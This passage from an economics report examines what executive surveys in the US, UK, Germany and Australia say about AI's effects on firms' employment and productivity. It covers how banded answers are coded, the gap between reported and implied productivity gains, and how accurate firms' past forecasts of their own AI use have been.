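The 8% of firms that expect large cuts contribute −0.60 to the total, more than the −0.45 from the 18% that expect small ones. The result therefore depends heavily on the size of cut assumed for a few firms, since "more than 5%" could be 6% or 60%. The table shows the totals for the same answers under other assumptions.

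| Value of a small change | Value of a large change | Average expected effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7.5% | −0.7% (as published) |
| 2.5% | 5% | −0.5% |
| 2.5% | 15% | −1.1% |
| 1% | 7.5% | −0.5% |
| 1% | 5% | −0.4% |

All of these assumptions are defensible, so the answers are consistent with a fall of between 0.4% and 1.1%. The true range extends beyond 1.1%, because cuts can be very large. If firms with 1% of employment planned to halve their staff, counting them at 50% instead of 7.5% would add 0.4 percentage points to the average fall.

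The answer categories also suit small firms badly. In a firm with fewer than 20 employees, one job is more than 5% of the total, so cutting even one whole job is too much to count as "small". A firm of ten that expects to lose one post has to tick the same box as a bank that plans to cut a third of its staff. All the surveys except the Australian one weight by employment, which reduces the problem. It would be better to ask for a number. SBU executives already forecast their sales and employment in numbers, so they could probably do the same for AI's effect.

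Yotzov and colleagues weight each country by its number of replies when they average across countries, so Germany, with about 2,500 replies, counts more than twice as much as the US, with about 1,000. German firms expected almost no effect on jobs, while US firms expected a fall of 1.2%. Yotzov and colleagues convert the average expected fall of 0.7% into about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028 across the four countries, but 1.2% of the roughly 160 million US jobs is already 1.9 million. Weighting countries by the size of their workforces would give a larger total.

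The CFO Survey offered seven answer choices instead of five. Baslandze and colleagues count changes of 1% to 5% as 3%, changes of 5% to 10% as 7.5%, and anything larger as 15%. Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to cut their employment by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller firms expected a rise of 0.08%. Both groups reported a fall of 0.01% in 2025. After weighting the firms to match the economy, the researchers estimated that firms expected 501,836 fewer jobs in 2026, just under 0.4% of the total. More than three-quarters of the cuts were in finance and high-skill services. The estimates for manufacturing and construction, and for low-skill services, were too uncertain to rule out zero.

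The precision of 501,836 is misleading. The published 95% confidence interval runs from about 262,000 to 741,000, and it covers only the uncertainty from surveying a sample of firms. Using different values for the top and bottom boxes would shift the whole interval.

The CFO Survey and the SBU agree on the rough size of the effect. The SBU's fall of 1.2% over three years is 0.4% a year, the same as the CFO Survey's figure for 2026. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since the Atlanta Fed helps to run both surveys and both rely on executives' judgement. Still, the surveys used different panels, answer options and periods, so it would be surprising if both had missed an expected effect several times larger.

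Headlines about the share of firms that expect job cuts can make the effect sound much larger than forecasts of average employment do. The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026) reported a Deloitte survey in which 52% of UK finance chiefs expected AI to reduce headcount. If each of those firms made a small cut of 2.5% and the others made no change, average employment would fall by 1.3%, close to the DMP's forecast of a 1.4% fall for the UK. The two surveys don't measure the same thing, because Deloitte's finance chiefs work mostly at large businesses and were looking one year ahead instead of three, but their results are closer than "more than half" and "1.4%" suggest.

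In early 2025, UK firms in the DMP expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.4%. Because the question and the coding stayed the same, this change is more informative than either figure alone.

### Executives expect cuts and employees expect growth

Yotzov and colleagues also put the questions to about 3,000 US employees in December 2025. The table gives the average effects of AI on employment that each group reported or expected.

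| Respondents | Past three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| US executives (SBU) | −0.09% | −1.19% |
| UK executives (DMP) | −0.14% | −1.36% |
| German executives | +0.07% | −0.06% |
| Australian executives | +0.32% | +0.05% |
| Executives in all four countries | 0.00% | −0.68% |
| US employees | +0.33% | +0.45% |

The paper's abstract compares the 0.5% rise that employees expected with the 0.7% fall that executives expected, but the 0.7% is a four-country average. All the employees were in the US, so they should be compared with US executives, who expected a fall of 1.2%. That makes the gap about 1.6 points rather than 1.1.

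The two groups also disagree about the past by about 0.4 points, which optimism about future technology can't explain. Either at least one group is misjudging what has already happened, or the groups are describing different firms. The second explanation is possible because Yotzov and colleagues did not survey employees of the firms in the SBU.

The employee survey also leaves out the people most likely to report job losses from AI. It covers only people who had worked for pay in the previous week, and asks about their current employer. It therefore misses anyone who lost a job to AI and hasn't found another, and those who have found one describe their new employer, which was hiring.

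Executives are in a better position than employees to know about future hiring. A warehouse worker has no way to know that the finance chief has decided to leave six office vacancies unfilled next year. Employees are more likely to notice a new colleague hired to set up the AI system, and they may also prefer not to think that their own jobs are at risk. But an executive's answer may reflect what the board hopes to save more than what the firm will manage to do. A survey of executives and staff at the same firms would show how much of the gap between their answers comes from differences in knowledge.

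Australian executives' answers about the past look more like those of US employees than those of US executives. This might be partly because the Australian survey counts every firm equally, which gives small firms more influence, and small US firms in the CFO Survey were also slightly more positive about jobs.

### Separating AI from everything else

Firms can most easily tell whether AI caused a layoff, because somebody decided on it and probably wrote down a reason. AI's role is much harder to judge when a vacancy stays empty for several reasons.

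UK firms have recently had reasons other than AI not to hire. According to Heaton's summary, the Bank of England's November 2026 Monetary Policy Report attributes most of the recent rise in output per worker to weak hiring, for which it gives two main causes. Firms that held on to spare staff in 2022 and 2023, when recruitment was difficult, have stopped doing so. Higher minimum wages and employers' National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax, have also reduced lower-paid jobs. DMP firms still report that AI has had close to zero effect on employment so far.

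The DMP's industry figures show how these causes could get mixed up. Accommodation and food businesses had the lowest AI use rate of the 14 UK industries, at 58%, but reported one of the largest falls in employment due to AI over the past three years, at 0.4%. They expected a further fall of 1.8%, second only to the 2.0% expected in wholesale and retail. Professional and scientific firms had the highest AI use rate, at 87%, but reported a past fall of only 0.2% and expected a further fall of 1.2%.

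Hotels, restaurants and shops employ many people at or near the minimum wage. Some of their executives may be blaming AI for job cuts that higher wage costs caused. Or higher wages may have made it worth paying for software that takes orders or plans shifts. In that case, wages and AI caused the cuts together, and there is no correct figure for AI's share. The differences between industries are also small, so chance could explain some of them.

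Yotzov and colleagues found a related pattern among 2,793 UK firms. Those that expected faster employment growth overall also expected AI to do less damage to jobs. An extra ten points of expected growth was associated with an expected AI effect about half a point less negative, after the researchers controlled for size, industry and other characteristics. AI may be making some firms shrink, but executives at struggling firms may also give gloomy answers to every question about jobs, including the one about AI.

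Surveys understate AI's effect when managers don't attribute an unfilled post to it, and overstate the effect when executives credit new technology rather than admit to weak orders. Companies face the same temptation when they announce layoffs publicly. Nobody knows which error is bigger. My guess is that the near-zero figures for past layoffs seem fairly reliable, since a layoff is hard to overlook, but the figures for hiring could be several times too high or too low.

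Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workplaces, a method that doesn't depend on executives' judgement, and estimated that AI chatbots had almost no effect on employment or earnings as of 2024. That supports the executives' reports of little effect so far, but it doesn't show whether the cuts they expect by 2028 will happen.

Forecasts of staffing effects also depend on what counts as an effect. In May 2026 the St. Louis Fed asked businesses in its district, which covers Arkansas and parts of six nearby states, about the year ahead. Nearly half expected AI to have no noticeable effect on staffing, according to TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?*. In the four-country surveys, a larger share, 63%, expected no impact over three years, even though a longer period should leave more time for change. Some firms in the St. Louis Fed survey may have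 taken "staffing" to include retraining or new duties as well as headcount.

### Jobs that no respondent can see

Even if every firm answered accurately about its own staff, the answers would miss some of the jobs that AI destroys and creates. BTOS asks how the firm's own use of AI affected its employment. A copywriting agency that uses no AI, but cuts staff after losing half its clients to chatbots, would have no job losses to report under this question. If the agency closes, it drops out of the survey.

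Freelancers are missing too, because they are not on anyone's payroll. A company that stops using a freelance translator can truthfully report that AI had no effect on its number of employees. A study by Teutloff and colleagues, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, found that ChatGPT lowered demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50% and raised demand for freelance machine-learning programming by 24%.

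The jobs figures also leave out job losses at rival firms. If an accounting firm uses AI to win clients and hires three people, while the rival that lost those clients uses no AI and cuts four jobs, BTOS records only the increase. This could be one reason AI users report increases about as often as decreases.

Leaving out new firms and extra demand, by contrast, makes the surveys too pessimistic about jobs. Some firms will open only because AI made them cheaper to start. Yotzov and colleagues note that the Census Bureau's projections of new US employers have been far above pre-pandemic levels since 2021 and have risen further since early 2025, though AI may not be the cause. Any extra spending will also create some jobs at firms that never link them to AI. Bank Underground describes the long-run effect on employment as the balance between displacement and other channels like these, which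 may work at different speeds.

Yotzov and colleagues' figure of 1.75 million jobs is therefore a forecast of staffing changes at existing firms. A forecast of total employment would also need estimates for closures, new firms, freelancers and extra demand, none of which executives can supply.

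## Can firms say what AI has done to productivity?

At the end of 2025, US financial executives estimated that AI had raised their firms' output per worker by 1.8% over the past year. In the same survey, their estimates of AI's effect on revenue and staff numbers implied a gain of only 0.6%. "Productivity" is less clearly defined than "job", and surveys don't all use it to mean the same thing.

### What surveys call productivity

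Official labour productivity is output per hour worked. Statisticians adjust output for inflation and, for the business sector as a whole, subtract what firms buy from one another. Very few executives calculate this for their own firms, so surveys ask them for information they can provide more easily.

| Measure | Source | Removes price rises? | Subtracts bought-in services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of sales per employee | SBU, DMP, German and Australian panels | Only if the respondent does | No |
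| "Output per worker", as reported | CFO Survey | Up to the respondent | Up to the respondent |
| Revenue per employee, as implied | CFO Survey | No | No |
| Labour productivity, business sector | BLS | Yes | Yes |
| TFP, major industries | BLS | Yes | Yes |

A marketing agency with 20 employees and $4 million in sales has revenue of $200,000 per employee. If it raises its prices by 2%, revenue per employee rises by 2% even though the staff produce the same as before. Official statisticians would remove that increase, unless the agency's campaigns had improved. In that case they should count part of it as extra output, but it is hard to say how much. This problem already exists for software, where Carollo and colleagues think recent price rises may partly reflect new AI features.

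Changes in what a firm buys from outside can raise value added without raising sales per employee, or the reverse. If AI lets the agency stop buying $60,000 of freelance copywriting, value added rises by 2% and sales per employee stay the same. If the agency spends $80,000 on AI tools and advertising to win $80,000 of new work, sales per employee rise by 2% and value added stays the same. If it replaces two employees with freelancers who do the same work, sales per employee rise by 11%, to about $222,000, though nobody is working faster.

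Time saved is even further from the official measure. An account manager who saves two hours in a 40-hour week could produce about 5% more per hour, but only if she spends them on equally useful work. If she spends them checking the AI's drafts, the agency's output doesn't change. An executive who has heard that staff are saving time might reasonably answer that AI has made them more productive, which would be true of the tasks but possibly not of the firm.

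### Two answers on one form

Alongside its questions on revenue and employment, the CFO Survey included a direct one on "Labor Productivity (output per worker)". Baslandze and colleagues call the answer to it the reported gain. The implied gain is the effect on revenue per employee that they calculate from the other two answers:

implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

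Firms with 500 or more employees expected AI to raise revenue by 1.8% in 2026 and to cut employment by 0.7%:

1.8 − (−0.7) = 2.5

Smaller firms also expected 1.8% more revenue, but with 0.1% more staff:

1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7

The published figures are 2.4% and 1.6%, probably because some executives answered only one of the two questions. Large firms therefore expected a bigger gain in revenue per employee only because they planned to employ fewer people.

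Baslandze and colleagues describe the 2.4% and 1.6% as medians, which must be a mistake. The researchers convert the banded answers into a handful of fixed values, and no two of those values differ by 1.6 or 2.4. The summary statistics in *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) show a median implied gain of zero in both years.

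| Gain due to AI | Mean | Median | Firm at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, 2025 | 1.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Implied, 2025 | 0.6% | 0% | 3% |
| Reported, expected for 2026 | 3.0% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Implied, expected for 2026 | 1.8% | 0% | 6% |

At least three-quarters of firms had an implied gain of zero or less in 2025, so the 0.6% average comes from a minority. Weighting the firms to match the economy barely changes the averages (0.6% and 1.9%). High-skill services and finance had the largest implied gains, and firms in both sectors expected more than 2% in 2026.

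Firms that invested in AI in 2025 had implied gains one percentage point higher than those that didn't. The amount they spent mattered much less. A firm that spent 10% more on AI had an implied gain only 0.01 points higher, and among firms that spent anything, the link between spending and gains in 2025 was too weak to distinguish from chance. AI tools may be cheap, with most of the benefit coming from having them, or executives who have paid for AI may tend to believe that it works.

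### Capital and everything else

Output per worker can rise because workers have more equipment or because the firm makes better use of what it has. Economists call the first of these capital deepening. To separate the two, Baslandze and colleagues use the standard formula:

implied gain = α × (change in capital − change in employment) + remainder

All the changes are those that executives attribute to AI, and α is the weight economists give to capital, usually about 0.3. Baslandze and colleagues use 0.4 for manufacturing and construction and 0.2 for low-skill services. For capital they take the book value of property, equipment and intangible assets such as software. Across large and small firms, executives expected AI to raise that value by about 0.8% in 2026 and to lower employment by about 0.1%. Capital per worker would therefore rise by 0.9%:

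0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

That is about 15% of the 1.8% implied gain, matching the share Baslandze and colleagues report. In the 1990s, by contrast, capital deepening and TFP contributed about equally to the productivity gains from information technology.

The 15% share from capital deepening is low partly because accountants don't count rented technology as a firm's capital. If the marketing agency rents computing power from a cloud company instead of buying a server, the rent counts as a running cost, like electricity, and the agency's capital doesn't rise. Subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones. When Baslandze and colleagues measured capital by firms' spending on AI hardware and in-house development, instead of executives' estimates of book value, the share from capital deepening was 16% in 2025 and 24% in 2026. Much of the capital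 behind AI belongs to the few technology companies that build data centres, so it doesn't appear in the accounts of the firms that use AI.

The remaining 85% is what Baslandze and colleagues call revenue-based TFP. It includes genuine efficiency, but also better products, higher prices, fatter profit margins and any change in what the firm buys from others. In the agency's case, the 2% price rise and the $80,000 of new work that cost $80,000 to win would both count as revenue-based TFP gains, and the saving on freelancers would not. (A footnote in the paper has purchased inputs the other way round, so that cheaper inputs make revenue-based TFP too high. The agency's arithmetic shows that they make it too low.)

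Based on executives' answers, firms that invested in AI mainly to develop products, or to reach and serve customers better, had implied gains about 0.8 points higher in 2025 than other AI investors. Firms that invested to cut costs had no consistent advantage. Revenue per employee rises by the same amount whether a firm improves its product, which is a gain for the economy, or wins a customer from a rival, which is mostly a transfer.

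### Why executives report more than they can show

Baslandze and colleagues compare the gap between reported and implied gains to the productivity paradox, economists' name for Solow's remark about computers. The comparison is loose, because Solow contrasted what everyone could see with official figures, while here both numbers come from the same executives. Even so, they favour the explanation that economists eventually gave for computers, that the gains take time to appear.

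Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson set out the theory in 2021 and called it the productivity J-curve. Suppose one of the agency's 20 employees spends a year rebuilding its reporting around AI. With 19 people serving clients, sales fall by 5% to $3.8 million, and so do sales per employee. The agency has also produced a new way of working that might be worth $200,000, but accountants don't record it as output. Two years later the 20 employees sell $4.4 million, and measured productivity is 10% above its original level. This overstates the gain, because the year of work that made it possible isn't counted as capital. Measured productivity dips and then climbs over time, like the letter J.

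As evidence of a delay, Baslandze and colleagues point out that in all four of their broad sectors, the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to the implied gains they expected for 2026. We would see this if revenue followed a year behind better work. The implied gain averages 0.6% for 2025 and 1.8% for 2026, while the reported gain averages 1.8% and 3.0%. But executives who always overstated the gain in output per worker by 1.2 points, and expected AI's gains to grow by 1.2 points, would produce the same averages. The implied gain for 2026 was also only a forecast, so the match doesn't show that any delayed revenue has arrived.

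The J-curve also depends on firms investing heavily in new ways of working, and it isn't clear that they are. Median planned spending on AI in 2026 was $357 per employee at small firms and $258 at large ones. The main investment in a J-curve is staff time, which these figures mostly leave out, so low spending doesn't rule one out. But if firms have bought subscriptions and reorganised little, they can expect a smaller delayed gain.

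Executives' loose use of the word "productivity" could explain the gap without any delay. Baslandze and colleagues accept that executives' idea of productivity goes beyond revenue per employee to things like smoother workflows, and the survey's other answers support this explanation. At small firms in 2025, executives reported gains of 1.7% in output per worker, 2.1% in the speed or accuracy of decisions and 1.5% in time spent on high-value tasks, but only 0.5% in revenue. Their answers on productivity were therefore much closer to their answers on how well the work was going than to their answers on sales.

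General optimism about AI wouldn't explain the gap between the productivity and revenue measures, because executives would overstate both. To create the gap, they would have to be more optimistic where the question is vaguer. This is plausible, since firms record revenue in their accounts but usually don't record output per worker. General optimism could still inflate the implied gain, however. The median firm in the survey had revenue of about $390,000 per employee, so a 1.8% gain would bring in about $7,000 per employee, roughly twenty times what the typical firm planned to spend on AI. The comparison is rough, because it sets an average gain against median spending, and extra revenue isn't profit. Still, either AI returns far more than firms spend on it, or firms have large costs that they don't record, or executives overestimate its effect.

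The answer bands may also explain some of the gap. Any change under 1% counts as "little to no change", so if AI raised the agency's revenue by 0.6% and cut its staff by 0.6%, the executive would tick that box for both, and the implied gain would be zero. But output per worker would have risen by 1.2%, so she would tick "1 to 5%" for that, which Baslandze and colleagues count as 3%. Reported gains still exceed implied ones when they use the top or bottom of each band instead of the middle, but this check can't recover small changes that executives reported as "little to no change".

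Loose wording probably accounts for more of the gap than delay does, though the evidence is thin. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking a random half of the panel about "output per worker" and the other half about sales per employee after inflation, compared with what it would have been without AI. Delay should affect both halves alike, so any difference would come from the wording. To test for delay, they could follow the firms that reported the largest gains for 2025 and check whether revenue per employee in their accounts grows faster than at similar firms over the next few years. If it doesn't, the executives were too optimistic or meant something else.

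### Little so far, more to come

The four-country surveys use a narrower measure, the volume of sales per employee, and executives report much smaller gains. In Yotzov and colleagues' results, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years, and the average reported gain was 0.29%.

| Country | No effect in past three years | Expected gain, next three years |
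|---|---|---|
| US | 91% | 2.3% |
| UK | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 89% | 1.4% |

For the next three years, 60% of firms expected AI to have no effect on productivity, 25% expected a gain of less than 5%, and 12% expected a larger one. That 12% of firms accounts for more than half of the average expected gain of 1.4%, so the average, as with jobs, depends heavily on the value the researchers assign to large changes.

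The SBU and the CFO Survey questioned US executives within a few weeks of each other and got roughly similar answers on jobs, but not on productivity. SBU executives put the gain so far at about 0.25% over three years, while CFO Survey executives put it at 0.6% (implied) or 1.8% (reported) for 2025 alone. SBU executives expect a future gain of 2.3%, or about 0.75% a year, compared with an implied 1.8% for 2026 in the CFO Survey. The answer bands are too similar to explain these differences. The wording may explain part of them, and so may the order of the questions, because the CFO Survey had already asked AI investors whether they invested to improve labour productivity. The makeup of each panel may matter as well. Whatever the cause, executives' productivity estimates evidently vary more from survey to survey than their answers on jobs do.

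The surveys also differ on where the gains will come from. SBU executives expected 2.3% more sales per employee and 1.2% fewer employees. Total sales would therefore rise by about 1%, and about half of the productivity gain would come from a smaller staff. In the CFO Survey, almost all of the expected gain would come from extra revenue.

The UK answers by industry mostly make sense. Information and communications firms reported the largest productivity gain so far, 0.8%, and expected another 2.8%. Hotels and restaurants, construction and recreational services expected far less. But hotels and restaurants also expected AI to cut their staff by 1.8%. Unless they expected sales per employee to rise by at least as much, their answers imply that AI will reduce their sales, which few can have meant. This is another reason to suspect that some of the job cuts they attribute to AI have other causes.

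UK firms that expected to hire more also expected larger productivity gains from AI, as did larger firms and those that pay more. Growing firms may well be better at using AI, but general mood could also explain the link, as it could for the answers on jobs. In early 2025 UK firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5% over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.9%.

### What official productivity figures can confirm

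In a Federal Reserve staff paper published on 12 November 2026, Carollo and colleagues find only a small effect from AI in the aggregate productivity figures so far. The recent pickup in productivity growth mostly predates generative AI. They think growth may rise further as firms build data centres and learn to use AI tools.

This fits the SBU well but is only weak confirmation, because a quarter of a percent over three years is less than 0.1 points a year, which official statistics can't distinguish from zero. The 1.8% gain that CFO Survey executives reported for 2025 would be much easier to detect. US labour productivity has grown by about 2% a year on average since the late 1940s, so if AI had raised productivity across the whole economy by 1.8% in one year, either growth would have almost doubled or growth from other sources would have nearly stopped. Federal Reserve economists are unlikely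 to have missed that. The reported gains may fairly describe how work is going, but they aren't estimates of official labour productivity.

BLS published the latest official productivity figures, for the third quarter of 2026, on 5 November, but GDP revisions are too large for any single quarter to show what AI has done to productivity. If hours worked stay the same, a revision like the one BEA made for the last quarter of 2025 lowers productivity growth by about a percentage point, more than the 0.75 points a year that US executives in the SBU expect from AI. Economists therefore look at averages over several years, and they also have to allow for weak hiring, which can raise output per worker for a while regardless of AI use.

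The data-centre boom makes the official figures even harder to interpret. Rubinton and Patro of the St. Louis Fed found that AI-related investment contributed about as much to GDP growth in 2025 as information technology did in the dot-com boom, or more. Building a data centre counts as output when the work is done, before the centre has helped any customers. AI could therefore raise official productivity even if the firms that use it had gained nothing, and a survey of ordinary firms would correctly show no gain.

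Fed officials are cautious about when AI will raise productivity. In *New technology, old questions*, a speech on 13 November, Fed vice chair Jefferson (2026) said that AI could raise productive capacity "substantially but gradually" (EconoTimes, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, 2026). He called the size and timing of the gains uncertain. Six days later he told a conference of central bankers that the AI buildout was already raising demand and inflation, and that any productivity gains that might lower inflation would come only "in the future" (Schneider, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, 2026). The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) similarly finds that AI might lower inflation but that there is no sign of it yet.

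At a Fed conference that same week, technology executives described major productivity gains, according to Brown (2026) in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*. Their more optimistic account is consistent with the surveys, because companies that build AI or write software are among those with the most to gain, while Baslandze and colleagues set out to describe typical firms.

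Central banks set interest rates every few weeks, so they can't wait for the official figures to show what AI has done to productivity. If US executives in the SBU are right, AI will add about three-quarters of a percentage point a year to productivity growth until the end of 2028. Even if they are right, economists will need most of those years to be confident that they can see the effect. San Francisco Fed president Daly (2026) argues in her speech *The AI Moment?* that policymakers need to look for early indicators, both in the data and in businesses themselves.

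## Do firms' predictions about AI come true?

Firms have usually predicted their own use of AI six months ahead to within about a percentage point. Their predictions were more accurate than assuming no change, but only slightly more accurate than a crude rule of thumb. Most of their predictions about jobs and productivity cover periods that have not ended yet, so the evidence on the accuracy of those is indirect.

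### Expected and actual use of AI

Every BTOS form has questions about current AI use and expected use over the next six months. For 2023 to 2026, Highfill and Samuels compared the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later. Adoption grew more slowly than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected pace. They describe this as a learning curve. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, the average error was within 2 percentage points.

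A forecast error of 2 percentage points is large when 5% of firms use AI, because it is 40% of the rate and more than the rate usually changed in half a year. When 21% of firms use AI, as in the second quarter of 2026, the same error is about a tenth of the rate. Other published BTOS figures allow a rough check of how accurate firms' forecasts were at different times. In the table, an error is the forecast minus the outcome, in percentage points.

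| When firms answered | Used AI then | Expected to within six months | Used AI about six months later | Firms' error | Error if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6% | 5.4% | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 5.7% | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Start of 2025 | 6–7% | 9% | 9% | 0 | −2 to −3 |
| Spring 2025 | 7% | 11% | 10% | +1 | −3 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 17.9% | 22% | 20.8% | +1.2 | −2.9 |
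| January to April 2026 | 18.9% | 20–23% | 23.3% | −0.3 to −3.3 | −4.4 |

The early figures come from Bonney and colleagues and *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025), and the figure for the start of 2025 comes from Allen. The 5.7% is calculated from Allen's statement that AI use grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, over the year to September 2025 (3.9 ÷ 0.68 = 5.7). Several entries are rounded and the gaps between dates vary from five to seven months, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

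Firms' predictions were better than a no-change forecast in nearly every row. The exception is February 2024, when AI use was about to stall but firms expected it to keep climbing. A forecast that repeated the rise of the previous five months would have done even worse, at 7.1%.

But firms also had an easy task, because AI use has risen almost without interruption and they always expected it to rise. A forecaster who added 2 points to the current rate each time would have missed by about 0.9 points on average over the first five rows, compared with about 0.7 for the firms and 2.1 for the no-change forecast. This comparison slightly favors the 2-point rule, since nobody knew in 2023 that 2 was a good number to add.

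Firms' predictions are more impressive when they anticipate a change in the pace of AI adoption, and they have done so once. Goldschlag points out that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its earlier trend. Actual use sped up at the start of 2025. Anthropic (2025) reports that it had reached 9.7% by early August, higher than the 2024 trend implied. This is encouraging, but firms had been wrong about the pace a few months before they got it right.

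In November 2025, the bureau changed its question from the use of AI "in producing goods or services" to its use in any business function. Forecasts made that August under the old wording fell due under the new one, so a direct comparison would make them look several points too low. The finding that firms now predict well therefore rests on very few comparisons under the new wording. In the main one, which TechInformed reports from the paper, over 20% of firms in the fourth quarter of 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

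The latest data provide little evidence that firms are getting better at predicting their AI use. In Census Bureau survey rounds from December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months. By early October, 24.6% were using it, so even the highest forecast was too low. Highfill and Samuels themselves want a longer series before calling the improvement a trend.

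The two questions also cover different lengths of time. A firm that expects in January to try AI in March and drop it in April should answer yes to the question about the next six months, but in July it should answer no to the question about the last two weeks. Expected use would therefore exceed actual use even if every firm predicted its own use correctly. Firms that don't know whether they will use AI have the opposite effect, because some of them may adopt it. In the winter of 2023–24, 6.5% of BTOS firms expected to use AI within six months and 22.9% did not know. If one in ten of the undecided firms had adopted it, that would have added more than 2 percentage points to actual use.

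The national match says little about single industries or firms. Accuracy varied greatly across industries, and late in 2025 both finance and professional services underestimated how fast their AI use would grow. Some of the variation is noise. If a sector's forecast and its outcome each have a standard error of 2 points, the middle of Goldschlag's range, the gap between them has one of about 2.8:

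√(2² + 2²) = 2.8

Individual firms could also be wrong in both directions while the totals agree. For example, if 22 firms in 100 expect to use AI and 21 later do, six of the 22 may have given up and five others may have started unexpectedly. The bureau could check this by comparing each firm's forecast with the same firm's answer about six months later.

### What firms expected AI to do for them

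BTOS contains one early forecast about jobs. In the winter of 2023–24, 6.1% of firms that planned to use AI expected it to reduce their employment over the next six months, and 6.5% expected an increase. The Census Bureau did not ask these firms in the summer of 2024 whether they had been right. When it next asked about AI's effect on employment, two years later, 2.0% of AI users reported a decrease and 2.3% reported an increase. The two groups were not the same firms, and the later one included many light users. Still, firms planning to adopt AI predicted changes in employment more than twice as often as users reported them at either date.

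Executives in the SBU and DMP also report almost no effect so far and expect a noticeable one soon. They may be right this time, because the tools have improved enormously since 2023. But firms already expected job effects soon when ChatGPT was a year old.

Highfill and Samuels' second test uses the 2019 Annual Business Survey, in which firms that used AI between 2016 and 2018 gave their reasons. The most common were better or more reliable processes, replacing outdated processes, automating tasks done by workers, and offering a wider range of goods or services. Highfill and Samuels compared industries by how much weight firms gave each motive, then looked at how output, inputs and TFP changed in those industries afterwards.

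The clearest result is that industries where firms had stressed a wider range of goods or services later had relatively faster growth in both TFP and labour productivity. Where firms had stressed automation, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount, though these industries used more capital and bought fewer outside services. Uses of AI were also associated with more research and development, which Highfill and Samuels read as a possible sign that firms are still planning changes.

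The weak link doesn't prove that the firms failed. Yotzov and colleagues cite estimates from the same survey that only 3% of firms, with 13% of workers, used AI. Suppose that every one of those firms had succeeded in automating and had cut its staff by 10%. Employment in an average industry would have fallen by 1.3%:

13% × 10% = 1.3%

That would be hard to find in industry data for years that include the pandemic. A motive such as "automating labour tasks" is also a poor forecast, because it doesn't specify an amount or a date, and a firm can automate a task and keep the worker. Testing several motives against several outcomes would produce a few significant results by chance. Data on individual firms would make a much better test. The AI of 2016 to 2018 also had little in common with the chatbots and agents that firms now buy.

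### Forecasts of ordinary sales and jobs

Executives have a much longer record of predicting their firms' sales and staff numbers. Every quarter, the SBU and DMP collect executives' forecasts of growth over the next twelve months, and a year later researchers compare these with what the firms report. Yotzov and colleagues find that the forecasts closely match the outcomes, which they say makes them more confident in the same executives' forecasts about AI.

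The CFO Survey's record is similar. Baslandze and colleagues compare year-ahead forecasts for revenue, prices, unit costs and wages with the outcomes the same firms reported, for 14 industries in each year from 2022 to 2025. Average forecasts were close to average outcomes on all four. Over a slightly longer period, executives' sales forecasts also followed sales across the US economy, but missed the strong recovery of 2021.

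These comparisons use averages, which hide how inaccurate individual executives' forecasts are. *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (Barrero 2019) studied the SBU's probability forecasts of sales growth. Executives were not too optimistic overall, and if anything, sales grew slightly faster than they forecast. But their probabilities implied a typical error of about 4 percentage points, and the actual typical error was close to 18.

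Both findings can be true because errors cancel. If 1,000 executives each miss by 18 points, some too high and some too low, their average misses by only about 0.6:

18 ÷ √1,000 = 0.6

Averaging firms' forecasts doesn't cancel their errors when the same event surprises everyone. In 2021 few executives foresaw how quickly demand would return, and the average forecast was wrong too. AI could easily cause a similar surprise.

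Barrero also found that managers give too much weight to current conditions. For every extra percentage point of sales growth at the time of the forecast, they overestimated the following year's growth by another 0.2 points. A manager whose sales are growing by 20% will therefore tend to overestimate by 3 points more than one whose sales are growing by 5%, and in a boom many firms make this mistake at the same time.

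It is unclear how this habit affects answers about AI. Executives who simply projected the past three years forward would expect almost no effect, but US and UK executives forecast a larger one. They must be relying on something else, perhaps their plans or the speed at which the tools improve. The habit could still affect answers indirectly, through the optimism of growing firms, which expected smaller job losses from AI.

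Overconfidence is a bigger problem because it has lasted for decades. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2010) uses more than 13,300 forecasts of the next year's return on the US stock market, collected over ten years by an earlier version of the CFO Survey. Executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges did. Even in the calmest quarters, only 59% did. The ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past returns spanned 42.2 points.

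Finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the stock market, which they aren't employed to forecast, also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own firms' projects. Experience helps only a little. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed executives who took part repeatedly and found that they widened their ranges after a miss. The forecasts themselves were unbiased on average, as in Barrero's study.

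Nobody can measure overconfidence in executives' forecasts of AI's effects, because the executives don't give ranges. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), executives give five scenarios with probabilities for next year's sales, but they choose only one of five answers for AI's effect on jobs over three years. An executive who answers "no impact" could be sure of it or have no idea.

### Working from home after 2020

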